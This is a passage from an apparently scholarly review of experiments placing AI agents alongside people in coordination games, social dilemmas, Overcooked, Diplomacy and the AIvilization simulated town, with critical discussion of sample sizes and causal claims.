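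Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity to one another. Before any interaction, the agents' sentences were much more alike than the people's, and the agents changed their wording less over the 40 rounds. With eight agents in the group, Chen and colleagues credit them with 60.7% of the final words. This measure corrects for group size, so 50% means equal use per head. For a word with a score of 60.7%, agents would account for about 44% of its early uses, which is more than their third of the group but less than half.

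Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with three more groups of 16 people and eight agents. Instructing the agents to keep their own wording lowered consensus by another 9.6% and increased their influence on the underlying ideas. Instructing them to adopt their partners' wording had no detectable effect on consensus but reduced their influence on the ideas. When the researchers replaced the model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a smaller version that was less consistent from round to round, consensus rose to 0.725.

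The main weakness is that each condition appears to have had only one group, since the number of people recruited is exactly enough to fill one 24-participant session per condition. Like the ten agents in an Emergence World town, the 24 participants in a session are not independent trials. The very small p-values reported are therefore evidence that these particular groups differed, but little evidence of what would happen in new groups. The dip with eight agents has the best support, because three groups using the larger model had low consensus under three different sets of instructions. The evidence for the improvement with three agents and for the recovery with 18 comes from one group each.

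The opinion experiment has the same problem. Its network was a grid of 25 positions, each starting with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. A participant saw the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. A new participant then took over. After eight rounds, a language model coded each statement as 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it, and 0 if it was neutral. Polarisation was the variance of these numbers, which is 0 when all statements fall into the same category and close to 1 when they divide evenly between the two sides.

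The mixed network ended with a polarisation of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the human network and an average of 0.36 for networks made up only of Grok agents. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed network. But the human and mixed networks each ran only once, while the agent-only network ran 21 times. The 95% confidence interval for the agent-only average, from 0.22 to 0.49, implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.3. If human and mixed networks vary nearly as much, chance could easily produce the 0.25 difference between them.

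Lower polarisation also may not mean compromise, because in the mixed network statements against the claim disappeared, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. Participants were guessing what others would accept, which may differ from what they believed. In agent-only runs, final polarisation was 0.36 when agents made this guess and 0.57 when they were asked for their own opinion. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* presents these results as preliminary, and its contribution is mainly the method.

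### Groups that need to spread out

In the road experiment, drivers do best when they make different choices. A road carrying n of the 20 drivers takes 20 + 80n/20 minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road. In every mixed room, a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it. People earned a larger bonus for shorter travel times.

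Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini responded to the warning by avoiding the named road. When all 20 drivers were agents, nearly all stayed on the crowded road for the whole game, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching. The table shows average travel times in minutes. The all-human and all-agent groups come from separate experiments.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Whole room | People | Agents | People choosing the named road |
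|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 | – |

The room average hardly changes until agents are in the majority, because until then there are enough people to balance the roads. If ten agents take one road, ten people can restore the balance by taking the other. If 15 agents take one road, the best five people can do is all take the other, which gives the agents a journey of 80 minutes and the people one of 40. The results were very close to these times. With ten agents, the agents' journeys were nine minutes longer than the people's, a difference that the room average alone would hide. If the agents were choosing roads for clients, those clients would spend the extra time travelling.

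People clearly changed their choices in rooms with AI agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* calculates that if people had behaved as they did in the all-human rooms, imbalance (the average distance of a road's share of drivers from one half) would have been about 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35 with 5, 10 and 15 agents. The observed values were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.26. With 15 agents, the share of people choosing the named road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. This is much clearer evidence that a group's makeup changes its members' behavior than the claim about Kade in Emergence World's mixed-model town, because the effect appears across many people and rooms.

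People didn't need to know what share of the drivers in their room were AI to adapt. When asked at the end to estimate that share, people in rooms with 25%, 50% and 75% agents gave average answers of 63%, 67% and 69%. They may simply have learned that one road was usually faster.

The researchers registered their main test before collecting the data, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards. They organised the 24 rooms into eight blocks, each with one room of each composition, and measured how much imbalance grew within a block as the number of agents rose. Imbalance grew in all eight blocks, by an average of 0.095 for every five additional agents. If the number of agents had no effect and each block were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, the chance of a rise in all eight would be 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

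That calculation treats the blocks as independent, but some blocks recruited people during the same period. Combining those blocks leaves 16 or only 4 possible combinations of signs, depending on how they are grouped, so the lowest possible p-values become 6% and 25%. The results all pointed in the same direction, but under these stricter assumptions there were too few independent units for a convincing test.

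The design also limits causal claims. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so people who arrived early were more likely to play with few agents, and they might differ from those who came later. The researchers also allowed some extra attempts after seeing initial results. These problems make it less certain how much the agents changed people's choices. They are unlikely to explain the high imbalance with 15 agents, because when nearly all 15 choose the same road, the imbalance is large whatever the people do.

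Other agents might not behave the same way. In agent-only tests, the warning moved Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same direction, but neither got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini didn't get stuck either when it could reason before answering. The newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck even without the warning. Without the warning, groups of 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 64 minutes. The people's advantage in the mixed rooms therefore came from a predictable mistake by one model. Mixed rooms without the warning would show whether people gain anything when the agents don't make that mistake.

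Variety helps in a different way in the word-guessing game. Ten players take turns. Each makes ten guesses at a hidden word and gets a score for how close each guess is in meaning. The next player sees only the best guess so far. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Mixed games had the highest average score, at 87.8. Gemini-only games averaged 65.3, and human-only games fell in between. Without people, Gemini agents chose words close to the hint they received in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. People tried more distant words when the hint scored badly. In mixed games, the agents scored much higher than in Gemini-only games, while people scored about the same as in human-only games. Most of the improvement over human-only games must therefore have come from the agents' turns, which benefited from better hints.

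Gemini and GPT-5.1 together averaged 72.8, compared with 65.3 and 64.1 alone. Replacing half of Gemini's turns with GPT-5.1 turns therefore produced about a third of the gain from replacing them with human turns. This makes it less likely that the benefit of adding people comes simply from having two kinds of player.

The mixed games' advantage was mostly speed, since human games caught up in the last two rounds. The score averages all ten rounds, so early progress raises it. Players never worked together at the same time and shared only one word. The experiment is good evidence that human and agent guesses can complement each other, but weaker evidence about how a group of people and agents would organise a search.

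### Similarity among the agents

Agents running on the same model tend to make similar choices, and how useful this is depends on the task. In the shape game, the agents' similar descriptions gave a group a ready-made convention, but split it into two camps when neither side was large enough to prevail. When choosing roads, the agents did worse because they chose alike, while people benefited by taking the roads the agents left. In the word game, the agents' similarity kept them searching in the same area until people gave different hints.

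An AI share that is harmless in one task can be disruptive in another. Road use stayed balanced when agents replaced a quarter of the drivers, but consensus on the shape dropped sharply when agents replaced a third of the participants. These results don't test the tipping points in the mathematical models, since neither game is a social dilemma in which some participants follow a fixed cooperative rule.

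The four experiments usually changed the share of AI agents and the influence of a single model together. Adding ten copies of the same driver, for example, increases both the number of agents and the number making the same choice. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping ten agents in every room and varying how many models they run on. If similarity is the problem, rooms with several models should stay better balanced than rooms with one model and the same AI share.

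### What changes when people know

Disclosure can mean telling people that agents may be present, how many there are, or which partner is an agent. In each of the four experiments, all human participants received the same information, so comparing results across the experiments can't show the effect of disclosure.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested the effect of disclosure by changing only whether a bot was labelled human or AI. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and with a multiplier of 1.5, a contributor got back 0.375 of each token contributed. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average contribution.

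The label made no detectable difference, and a statistical test ruled out an average effect larger than five tokens in either direction. The bot's strategy also made little difference, even though one version contributed 100 tokens a round and another contributed none. People's contributions mainly followed what they and the group had given in the previous round.

The likely reason is that participants saw only the group's total. When the total was low, they couldn't tell whether the bot or another person was responsible, so they had little reason to give weight to the AI label. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups where individual contributions are hidden. The 236 participants formed only about 80 groups, roughly 13 for each combination of label and strategy. Forty-four participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did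 not change the main findings.

The bot followed a fixed rule and couldn't talk, but a language model can, and conversation makes a large difference to cooperation in pairs. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

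When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. This contrasts with earlier evidence of a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperate less with machines than with people. Anwar and Georgalos describe one experiment in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated less with it and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

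Their own result doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of at least nine in ten games and rarely defected first, so people who chose it over a human partner in another setting might be responding to its reliability. The experiment also had no human pairs who played without conversation, so it can't show whether there was a penalty for conversation to remove. A better test would pair all participants with the same model, but tell half of them it was a human and the other half it was an AI.

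People may also expect different abilities from an AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), participants played a game in which several players each choose a number and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If that fraction is two thirds and everyone chooses 30, the target is 20. Players who expect others to choose 20 should aim for about 13, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. The same people chose lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero cited the models' ability to reason and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. So telling people that they are playing against an AI can change their strategy without making them trust the other players less.

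In the shape experiment, people judged afterwards whether sampled partners had been human or AI. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description from a partner they judged to be AI, after accounting for how similar the description was to their own and to the group's. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding agents' identity would suppress a reaction that protects people's influence on group norms. But participants based these judgements on the descriptions, so they may have assumed that descriptions they disliked came from an AI. The reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but that group had only six people.

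### How close these groups come to an inhabited world

Everyone in these groups made a narrow choice, such as writing a sentence or picking a road, and nobody could take on a different job. The word game comes closest to division of labour, with people searching widely and agents working near the best guess, though every player had the same task. People also searched more widely than agents when the two played separately, so the difference didn't develop from playing together.

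Relationships had little chance to form either. Partners in the shape game changed every round, and each person in the opinion network took part only once. Drivers in the road experiment stayed in the same room for 40 rounds but couldn't tell whose choices had delayed them. The AI drivers remembered only their own last five journeys, which were listed in the prompt, and couldn't talk to other drivers, so they couldn't have developed the kind of grudge that Emergence World's relationship memory preserves.

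The crowding result is the most likely to carry over to a richer world, because it depends on many agents making the same choice about a scarce resource. In Minecraft, copies of one model might all head for the same iron deposit and leave another deposit to human players. The finding that an AI label makes no difference is much less likely to carry over, because people in a village can see who repairs the wall and who takes food from the chest. That removes the condition that Mutzner and colleagues consider essential to their result.

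*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform that makes it easier to run live experiments in which people and language-model agents can chat, vote and complete tasks together. During a year of public access, 88 researchers created 597 experiments on it, with 9,195 participants. Some of these experiments involved only humans.

A more informative experiment could use the fishing game. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups with different numbers of agents, label the agents as AI in half the groups, and bring the same groups back over several days. Half the groups would see each fisher's catch, and the rest would see only the total. If the label affected people's behavior only when they could see individual catches, their reactions to AI would depend on knowing who had overfished.

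## AI agents as teammates and opponents of human players

Players in a fast game must coordinate more closely than people choosing a road or paying into a common pot. In a cooking game, for example, two cooks who want to use the same doorway have about a second to decide who goes first. An agent that excels with copies of itself can be a poor partner for a person in such a game, because it has learned conventions through self-play that the person doesn't know.

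### Two ends of a counter

Suppose two cooks stand on opposite sides of a long counter. One puts down onions and the other picks them up, each using the left or right end. They make 10 soups in a game if they use the same end and none if they use different ends.

In self-play, both cooks follow the same policy. If it chooses the left end with probability p, the average score is

10[p² + (1 − p)²]

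When an agent trains with a copy of itself, and the two score 10 for choosing the same end and 0 otherwise, their average score is 5 if each chooses the left end with probability p = 0.5. If p drifts to 0.6 by chance, the average rises to 5.2, so training pushes p up further until the agent always chooses the left end and scores 10. If p drifts below 0.5 instead, training leads the agent to always choose the right end. Two agents from separate training runs therefore score 10 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 5. An agent also averages 5 with a person who is equally likely to prefer either end, which can't be predicted from its perfect training score.

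*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand.

Self-play has been much more successful at producing opponents than teammates. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the move that should earn both players 8, but they get 1 when the person makes a mistake. Beating people is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work with them.

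One remedy is to choose a method that needs no private agreement. Suppose the counter also has a hatch in the middle, and the cooks can make 9 soups if both use it. Agents trained by self-play avoid the hatch because 9 is less than 10. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) trains the agent with a copy whose labels for equivalent options are randomly swapped, so the copy's "left" may be the agent's "right". Choosing an end then yields 5 soups on average, while the hatch still yields 9. Formally, other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

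Hu and colleagues used a game with ten levers to test other-play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Two players scored only if they pulled the same lever. Nine of the levers paid 1 point and the tenth paid 0.9. Self-play agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate, whereas other-play agents all chose the tenth lever. In preliminary tests of the card game Hanabi, other-play agents also scored higher with people than self-play agents did. But the designer has to know which options are equivalent, and many kitchens in cooking games have no distinctive option like the tenth lever.

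### Learning from recorded human play

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent by having it practise with an imitation of a human player. They built the simplified version of Overcooked that later researchers adopted, and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. To make the imitation, they trained a network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next move, a technique called behaviour cloning. The agent then learned by reinforcement, playing first with a copy of itself and gradually more with the imitation. They made a second imitation from the other half of the recordings for testing.

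In the human study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained with an imitation of human players, and the other two had trained only with other agents. The agents trained with the imitation scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of the two in the remaining two kitchens.

The advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person couldn't do. A team can therefore score reasonably well even when the person does all the adapting.

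Carroll and colleagues' observations of who gave way support this, though they present them as speculative. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected traffic to go one way and kept colliding with people until the person moved. The agent trained with the imitation insisted on the shorter route when fetching soup with a plate, but tended to accept the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

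The method also depends on the quality of the imitation, which was poor in two of the kitchens. It needs new recordings for each kitchen. These are early results, and the next method soon outperformed this one.

### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the imitation of human players with a varied collection of agents, a method they called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, which let the agents settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to achieve the highest average score with all of them.

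Such an agent can learn to adapt to its partner at the counter. Suppose a game consists of ten passes, each worth one soup, and half the training partners always use the left end while half always use the right. The agent can try one end and then use whichever end its partner used. The first pass succeeds half the time and the other nine always succeed, so the agent averages 9.5 soups, compared with 5 without adapting.

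This calculation assumes that the partner never adapts. If a person also moves to wherever the agent was, the two swap ends and can keep missing each other until one of them stays put. If each changes ends only half the time after a miss, they have a 50% chance of matching on the next pass. An agent can't learn this from frozen partners, because they never adjust to it.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Agents trained with fictitious co-play achieved the highest average team score, ahead of agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitation of human play. People also preferred them to the other three. People preferred the agent trained with an imitation to the one trained in a population, although the two did not clearly differ in number of deliveries, so preference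 didn't simply follow the score.

A participant wrote that "some of my partners seemed to know they needed to move around me". The agents also differed in how they used the two pots. People used both almost equally, as did the fictitious co-play agent, but the other agents strongly preferred one. Carroll and colleagues had earlier seen such a preference hinder cooperation when a self-play agent waited at one pot while its human partner filled the other.

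Unskilled training partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of deliveries in simulated tests.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions of each partner | Trained only with finished partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the agent still makes 8.6 deliveries with a partner acting at random. Such a partner can contribute little, so the agent must be doing most of the work itself. That is useful with a beginner, but a high score with many partners doesn't prove that the agent cooperates with them. Running each player alone, as Mao and Perrault did with their trained cooks, would help to distinguish cooperation from self-sufficiency.

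### New people in new kitchens

Fictitious co-play trains an agent for one kitchen at a time. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the partner and the kitchen. The researchers trained six self-play partners in randomly generated kitchens and saved versions of each from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again in many kitchens.

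The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Training maximised

average team reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets how much prediction matters. An onion may appear in a pot because the partner put it there, so predicting the kitchen accurately requires some anticipation of what the partner will do.

In the human test, 73 people each played six short games in one of two kitchens, one game with each kind of agent, in random order. The new agent achieved the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way. These results are strong evidence that an agent can cope with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar kitchen at the same time, at least within one simple game.

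The reason the method works is less clear. The rival that had also trained in many kitchens lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so the scores from games with humans don't separate the effects of the two. In agent-only tests, removing prediction clearly lowered the score. Greater variety among the partners probably doesn't explain the method's success on its own, because Zhang and colleagues found less variety among their own method's partners than among a rival's (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.30 versus 0.43).

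The agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the upper pot held two onions and the right pot held one. With a well-trained AI partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the right pot, where the partner could add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended instead to fill the upper pot and make sure of one soup. Its internal estimate of people's skill loosely matched how much experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate tracks general skill better than a particular partner's intentions.

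### Who does which job

A team's score doesn't show how partners divided the work. In a human study of Overcooked, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) counted how many soups each partner delivered. People paired with an agent tended to deliver soups instead of loading onions, with no visible change in the score. Pairs of people, by contrast, improved from game to game, which suggests they were still working out a shared strategy.

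People's preference for deliveries doesn't show that they led. Delivering a soup is the rewarding moment of the game, so they may have enjoyed it more. The agent may also have reached the onions first and left people only the deliveries. Recording which player changes course after both go for the same job would measure leadership better.

Other recent studies have extended what researchers measure. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) recorded collisions as well as ratings of teamwork, and players didn't know which method had produced their partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, with at least four times as many steps as was typical in earlier studies, so that partners had time to adapt. Players then answered questions about trust, workload and satisfaction. *CooT* (2025) asked people to rank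 agents from best to worst, which shows their favourite but not whether they would choose to play with it again.

Most of these games pair one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also placed two people in a kitchen with an agent, in a study with 30 participants. This is a harder test of adaptation because the two people may have conflicting habits, and an agent that follows one may get in the other's way.

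### Agents that can ask and explain

Saying "I'll use the left end" would solve the problem at the counter. Language-model agents can say this, and they can ask when they are unsure.

Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, studied such agents in a small two-dimensional game world. Two players had to recolour four boxes to match four others, using flowers and other materials. One player started with an axe and the other with a pickaxe, and neither could give their tool to the other. Some colours required a particular tool, so neither player could finish alone.

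In the study, 27 participants played 77 games, at least two each, with agents that ran on the model GLM-4.6 and could chat with them. Participants mostly rated the agents and the experience favourably. They liked agents that concentrated on the task, announced their plans and took the initiative. They complained of slow responses, too much praise, and agents that seemed to work independently. Some had to give detailed instructions because the agent didn't understand the game well enough. A few suggested presenting the agent as a pet so that people would expect less of it.

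In one published transcript, Martha, apparently the human player, said she would colour the first two boxes and asked the agent Eira to do the third. Eira did so, but couldn't work out how to give Martha its axe. Later Martha told Eira to use the axe on a mossy tree to get green. Martha assigned the work and supplied the missing knowledge, while Eira did its share and reported what it had done. This is a single game, so it can't show how often people took the lead.

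Shaji and colleagues also used language models to search the logs for five behaviours, including asking for clarification, planning around a partner and considering what the partner knows. All five appeared both in games with people and in agent-only games. They call the behaviours emergent because nobody trained the models specifically to produce them. But the prompt explains part of the result, because it instructed agents to tell others what they were doing and to write plans in a private notepad. The most common behaviour, reflecting on their own actions, often occurred in that notepad.

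Agents that talked more about coordination also didn't necessarily work together better. In agent-only games, pairs running on Qwen3-Coder asked the most questions and planned around each other the most, but finished only 50% of their games within the 30-minute limit. They often forgot which tools and actions they had. MiniMax-M2 pairs did much less of this questioning and planning, and one agent sometimes repeated the other's work, yet they finished 96% of their games. GLM-4.6 pairs finished 98%.

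The results with human players are encouraging but limited. The participants came from a master's programme in autonomous systems and a research institute for intelligent systems, so they probably knew more about AI than most players. They also had no human partner or silent agent for comparison, so we can't tell from their ratings whether conversation made the agent a better teammate. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the same agent with its chat disabled and comparing completion times as well as ratings.

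### Winning with people in Capture the Flag

In many games, people and agents cooperate within a team while competing against another team. In Capture the Flag, each team tries to take the other's flag and bring it home. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained a population of agents to play a version set in the three-dimensional shooter Quake. Carroll and colleagues report that teams combining these agents with people performed well.

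They also warn that such teams may win because the agent is individually skilled. Speed and accurate aim can make up for poor coordination against weaker opponents. In the kitchen game, speed doesn't help an agent that waits at the wrong end of the counter. Strouse and colleagues similarly note that training in a population can produce agents that cooperate with people in competitive team games, but had not produced reliable partners in purely cooperative ones.

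A win rate alone doesn't show whether a person contributed to a team that includes an agent. Suppose two people capture two flags per match, and replacing one of them with an agent raises this to five. If the agent also captures five with a teammate who stands still, the person contributed nothing to the score. If it captures only three, the other two flags came from the person's play or from cooperation between the two.

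### Cicero's plans and promises

Cooperation is temporary in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and compete for supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. They negotiate before submitting their moves. The powers start fairly balanced, so a player needs allies to advance, but each wants to win alone.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in ordinary English. Cicero combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them and plans its moves. The language model then writes messages that fit those moves. For example, if Cicero is playing France and plans to send a fleet to Portugal, it includes that order in the model's input.

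Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results could mean that Cicero was good at persuading people, or that it chose better moves.

Wongkamjan and colleagues investigated this in about two dozen further games between Cicero and people, which took over 200 hours of human play. Before negotiating, players recorded their planned moves. They also marked messages they considered lies and noted which opponents they thought were AI. The researchers then compared plans, messages and final moves. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, this counted as persuasion by England. If Germany agreed to go to Sweden but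 attacked Norway, it had broken a commitment.

Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. People could also reliably identify it as an AI. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as transactional and conclude that it relied on strategy more than on building alliances.

These measures are imperfect. Germany might change its mind because of something Russia wrote, or after another look at the board. The program used to extract promised moves from messages also made mistakes, though the players' ability to recognise Cicero doesn't depend on it.

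The researchers also ran 180 games with no human players, in which Cicero controlled all seven powers. Three powers could send messages, which in each game were either normal, limited to moves, or taken at random from old games. Limiting messages to moves produced the best result, but it gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

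This shows that Cicero doesn't need meaningful conversation to do well against its own copies, but it is much weaker evidence about games with people, for the same reason that self-play is a poor test of teamwork. Copies that plan in the same way may have little to tell each other, whereas a person might turn against a player who sends nonsense. A direct test would vary Cicero's messages in games against people while keeping its planner the same.

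Cicero's weakness at persuasion also doesn't show that current models are weak at it. In Anwar and Georgalos's Prisoner's Dilemma study, people cooperated much more after chatting with GPT-5.2. But both players in that game benefit from cooperating, so persuasion is easier there than with a rival who expects betrayal.

Social deduction games test that harder kind of persuasion. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile group and must deceive the rest. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes the game in a set of tests for language-model agents, with no human players. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36 out of 100 for the game but 76 for coordination, which a language model judged from the agents' plans and messages. The gap was even wider in a Minecraft building task, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 for coordination and 0.2 for the task. How well these older models planned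 and talked was therefore a poor guide to how well they played. Their success against each other also doesn't show that they could deceive people, who recognised Cicero even while losing to it.

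## Persistent worlds where people own, steer or talk to agents

In Overcooked and Diplomacy, a person and an agent play at the same time until the game ends. In a persistent world, an agent can keep acting for a person who is asleep, and other agents respond to what it does. AIvilization, the AI Village and Moltbook all work this way, but people have a different role in each. In AIvilization, people own agents that live in a simulated town. In the AI Village, they set the agents' goals and at first also chatted with them. On Moltbook, they register agents that then post alongside other agents.

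### How an owner's wish reaches other agents

An owner in AIvilization can steer an agent in three ways. A long-term goal enters the agent's memory and affects how its planner ranks tasks. A command, such as to buy ten fish or sleep for eight hours, takes effect at once, and the agent's record of the outcome can later change its habits. The owner can also chat with the agent. According to *AIvilization v0*, the town's clock runs seven times as fast as real time, so 56 hours pass in the town while an owner is away for eight.

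Suppose an owner wants an agent to become a doctor. The job requires an education score of at least 207, and an agent can gain one point by reading a book for an hour. It therefore buys 200 books. The seller is a pool of books and coins run by the program, which sets prices so that

books in the pool × coins in the pool = constant

If the pool starts with 1,000 books and 100,000 coins (invented numbers), a book costs about 100 coins. Buying 200 books costs 25,000 coins, because the number of books times the number of coins in the pool must stay the same (800 × 125,000 = 1,000 × 100,000). The next book then costs about 156 coins. Another agent may respond to the higher price by making books to sell or by giving up its own studies.

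The agent's progress can also prevent another agent from becoming a doctor. Doctors must have at least 207 points and be among the 28% of agents with the highest education scores, so when one agent moves into that group, another drops out. The bookmaker and the rejected applicant may both change their plans because of the first owner's instruction, though neither has seen it.

### AIvilization's markets and social classes

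The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) announced a six-week experiment with 100,000 agents, but the counts from the run itself are lower. The Decoder covered it under the title *"Aivilization" experiment lets over 22,000 AI agents model what future societies could become*, and the researchers later analysed records from 26,434 agents. They thank "tens of thousands of players", who took part as owners of agents, not as residents of the world.

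Agents need food, sleep and sometimes a doctor to keep working. They can make goods themselves or buy them. Making one computer chip from scratch takes eight units of wood and ore and almost 31 hours of work, not counting sleep, so an agent has good reason to buy parts that others have made.

The markets neither collapsed nor froze, and they resembled real markets in several ways. Large price changes were more common than under a normal distribution and came in clusters, and prices moved more when trading was heavy.

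The resemblance is weaker evidence of realistic behaviour than it seems. Excess kurtosis measures extreme changes and is 0 for a normal distribution. A price that stays the same in 99 of every 100 five-minute intervals, and moves up or down by one fixed step in the other, would have an excess kurtosis of 97 without any sophisticated trading. Typical values in AIvilization ranged from 31 for industrial goods to 1,708 for raw materials. The pool's formula also makes larger net purchases move the price further, and clusters of large changes could arise because many owners log in at the same hours.

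The median price of industrial goods rose tenfold, while that of raw materials hardly changed. The pool's formula makes price proportional to 1/stock², so a tenfold rise means a pool has lost about two thirds of its stock. The rules probably contributed to the demand for industrial goods, because an agent needs a transistor to enter a management job and a circuit board to enter the top tier.

Wealth and education also rose together across jobs, as these five examples show.

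| Job | Agents | Minimum education | Median education | Base hourly wage, coins | Median wealth, million coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 3,519 | 0 | 20 | 250 | 0.03 |
| Cashier | 768 | 78 | 87 | 301 | 0.47 |
| Teacher | 527 | 176 | 316 | 380 | 1.37 |
| Doctor | 141 | 207 | 345 | 429 | 2.32 |
| Chief executive | 176 | 604 | 1,293 | 1,411 | 7.97 |

The researchers call this emergent stratification, though the order of the jobs is largely their own design. They wrote the education requirements and the pay scale, and they made educated agents more productive. They did not set the size of the wealth gap. The median chief executive is about 300 times as rich as the median cleaner, although a chief executive's base wage is less than six times a cleaner's.

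Time probably explains part of this. A typical chief executive's education takes at least 1,293 hours of study, which is nearly eight real days even if the agent never sleeps, so an agent created in the last week of a run could not have finished it. Owners may also make a difference. HKUST credits the "patient guidance" of Chen Xingyan, a student on the development team, for her agent's rise to the top of the wealth ranking. Jobs don't explain everything, since one published profile belongs to a stock clerk with 192 million coins, which would take more than 80 game years to earn at the clerk's base wage.

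### How much steering changes an agent's self-portrait

The researchers also measured how closely steering goes along with changes in an agent's self-portrait, which covers its beliefs, mood, values, habits and personality and includes a diary. They turned successive portraits into vectors, based on short sequences of characters, and calculated

distance = 1 − cos(earlier portrait, later portrait)

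They then compared periods with and without messages from the owner for the same agent, using 13,173 agents with at least eight portraits each.

The distance was 0.0030 larger in periods with at least one message and 0.0084 larger in those with eight or more. Since the average distance was about 0.76, these differences are 0.4% and 1.1% of the usual change.

Owners may still have more influence than this result suggests. A goal set on the first day stays in the agent's memory during periods without messages, so comparing the agent with itself removes most of the goal's effect. The distance measures how much the wording changed, not whether it moved towards what the owner wanted. An owner who keeps telling a frugal agent to stay frugal might make its portrait more stable. The researchers only observed the public run, so cause and effect could also be reversed. For example, owners might write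 more after an agent loses its job.

The data don't show whether long-term prompts or chat reshape an agent more. The researchers suggest that prompts do so more than commands or chat, because only prompts had a statistically clear association after correction for multiple tests. But the estimate for chat was slightly larger than the one for prompts (0.0026 against 0.0022), though less precise.

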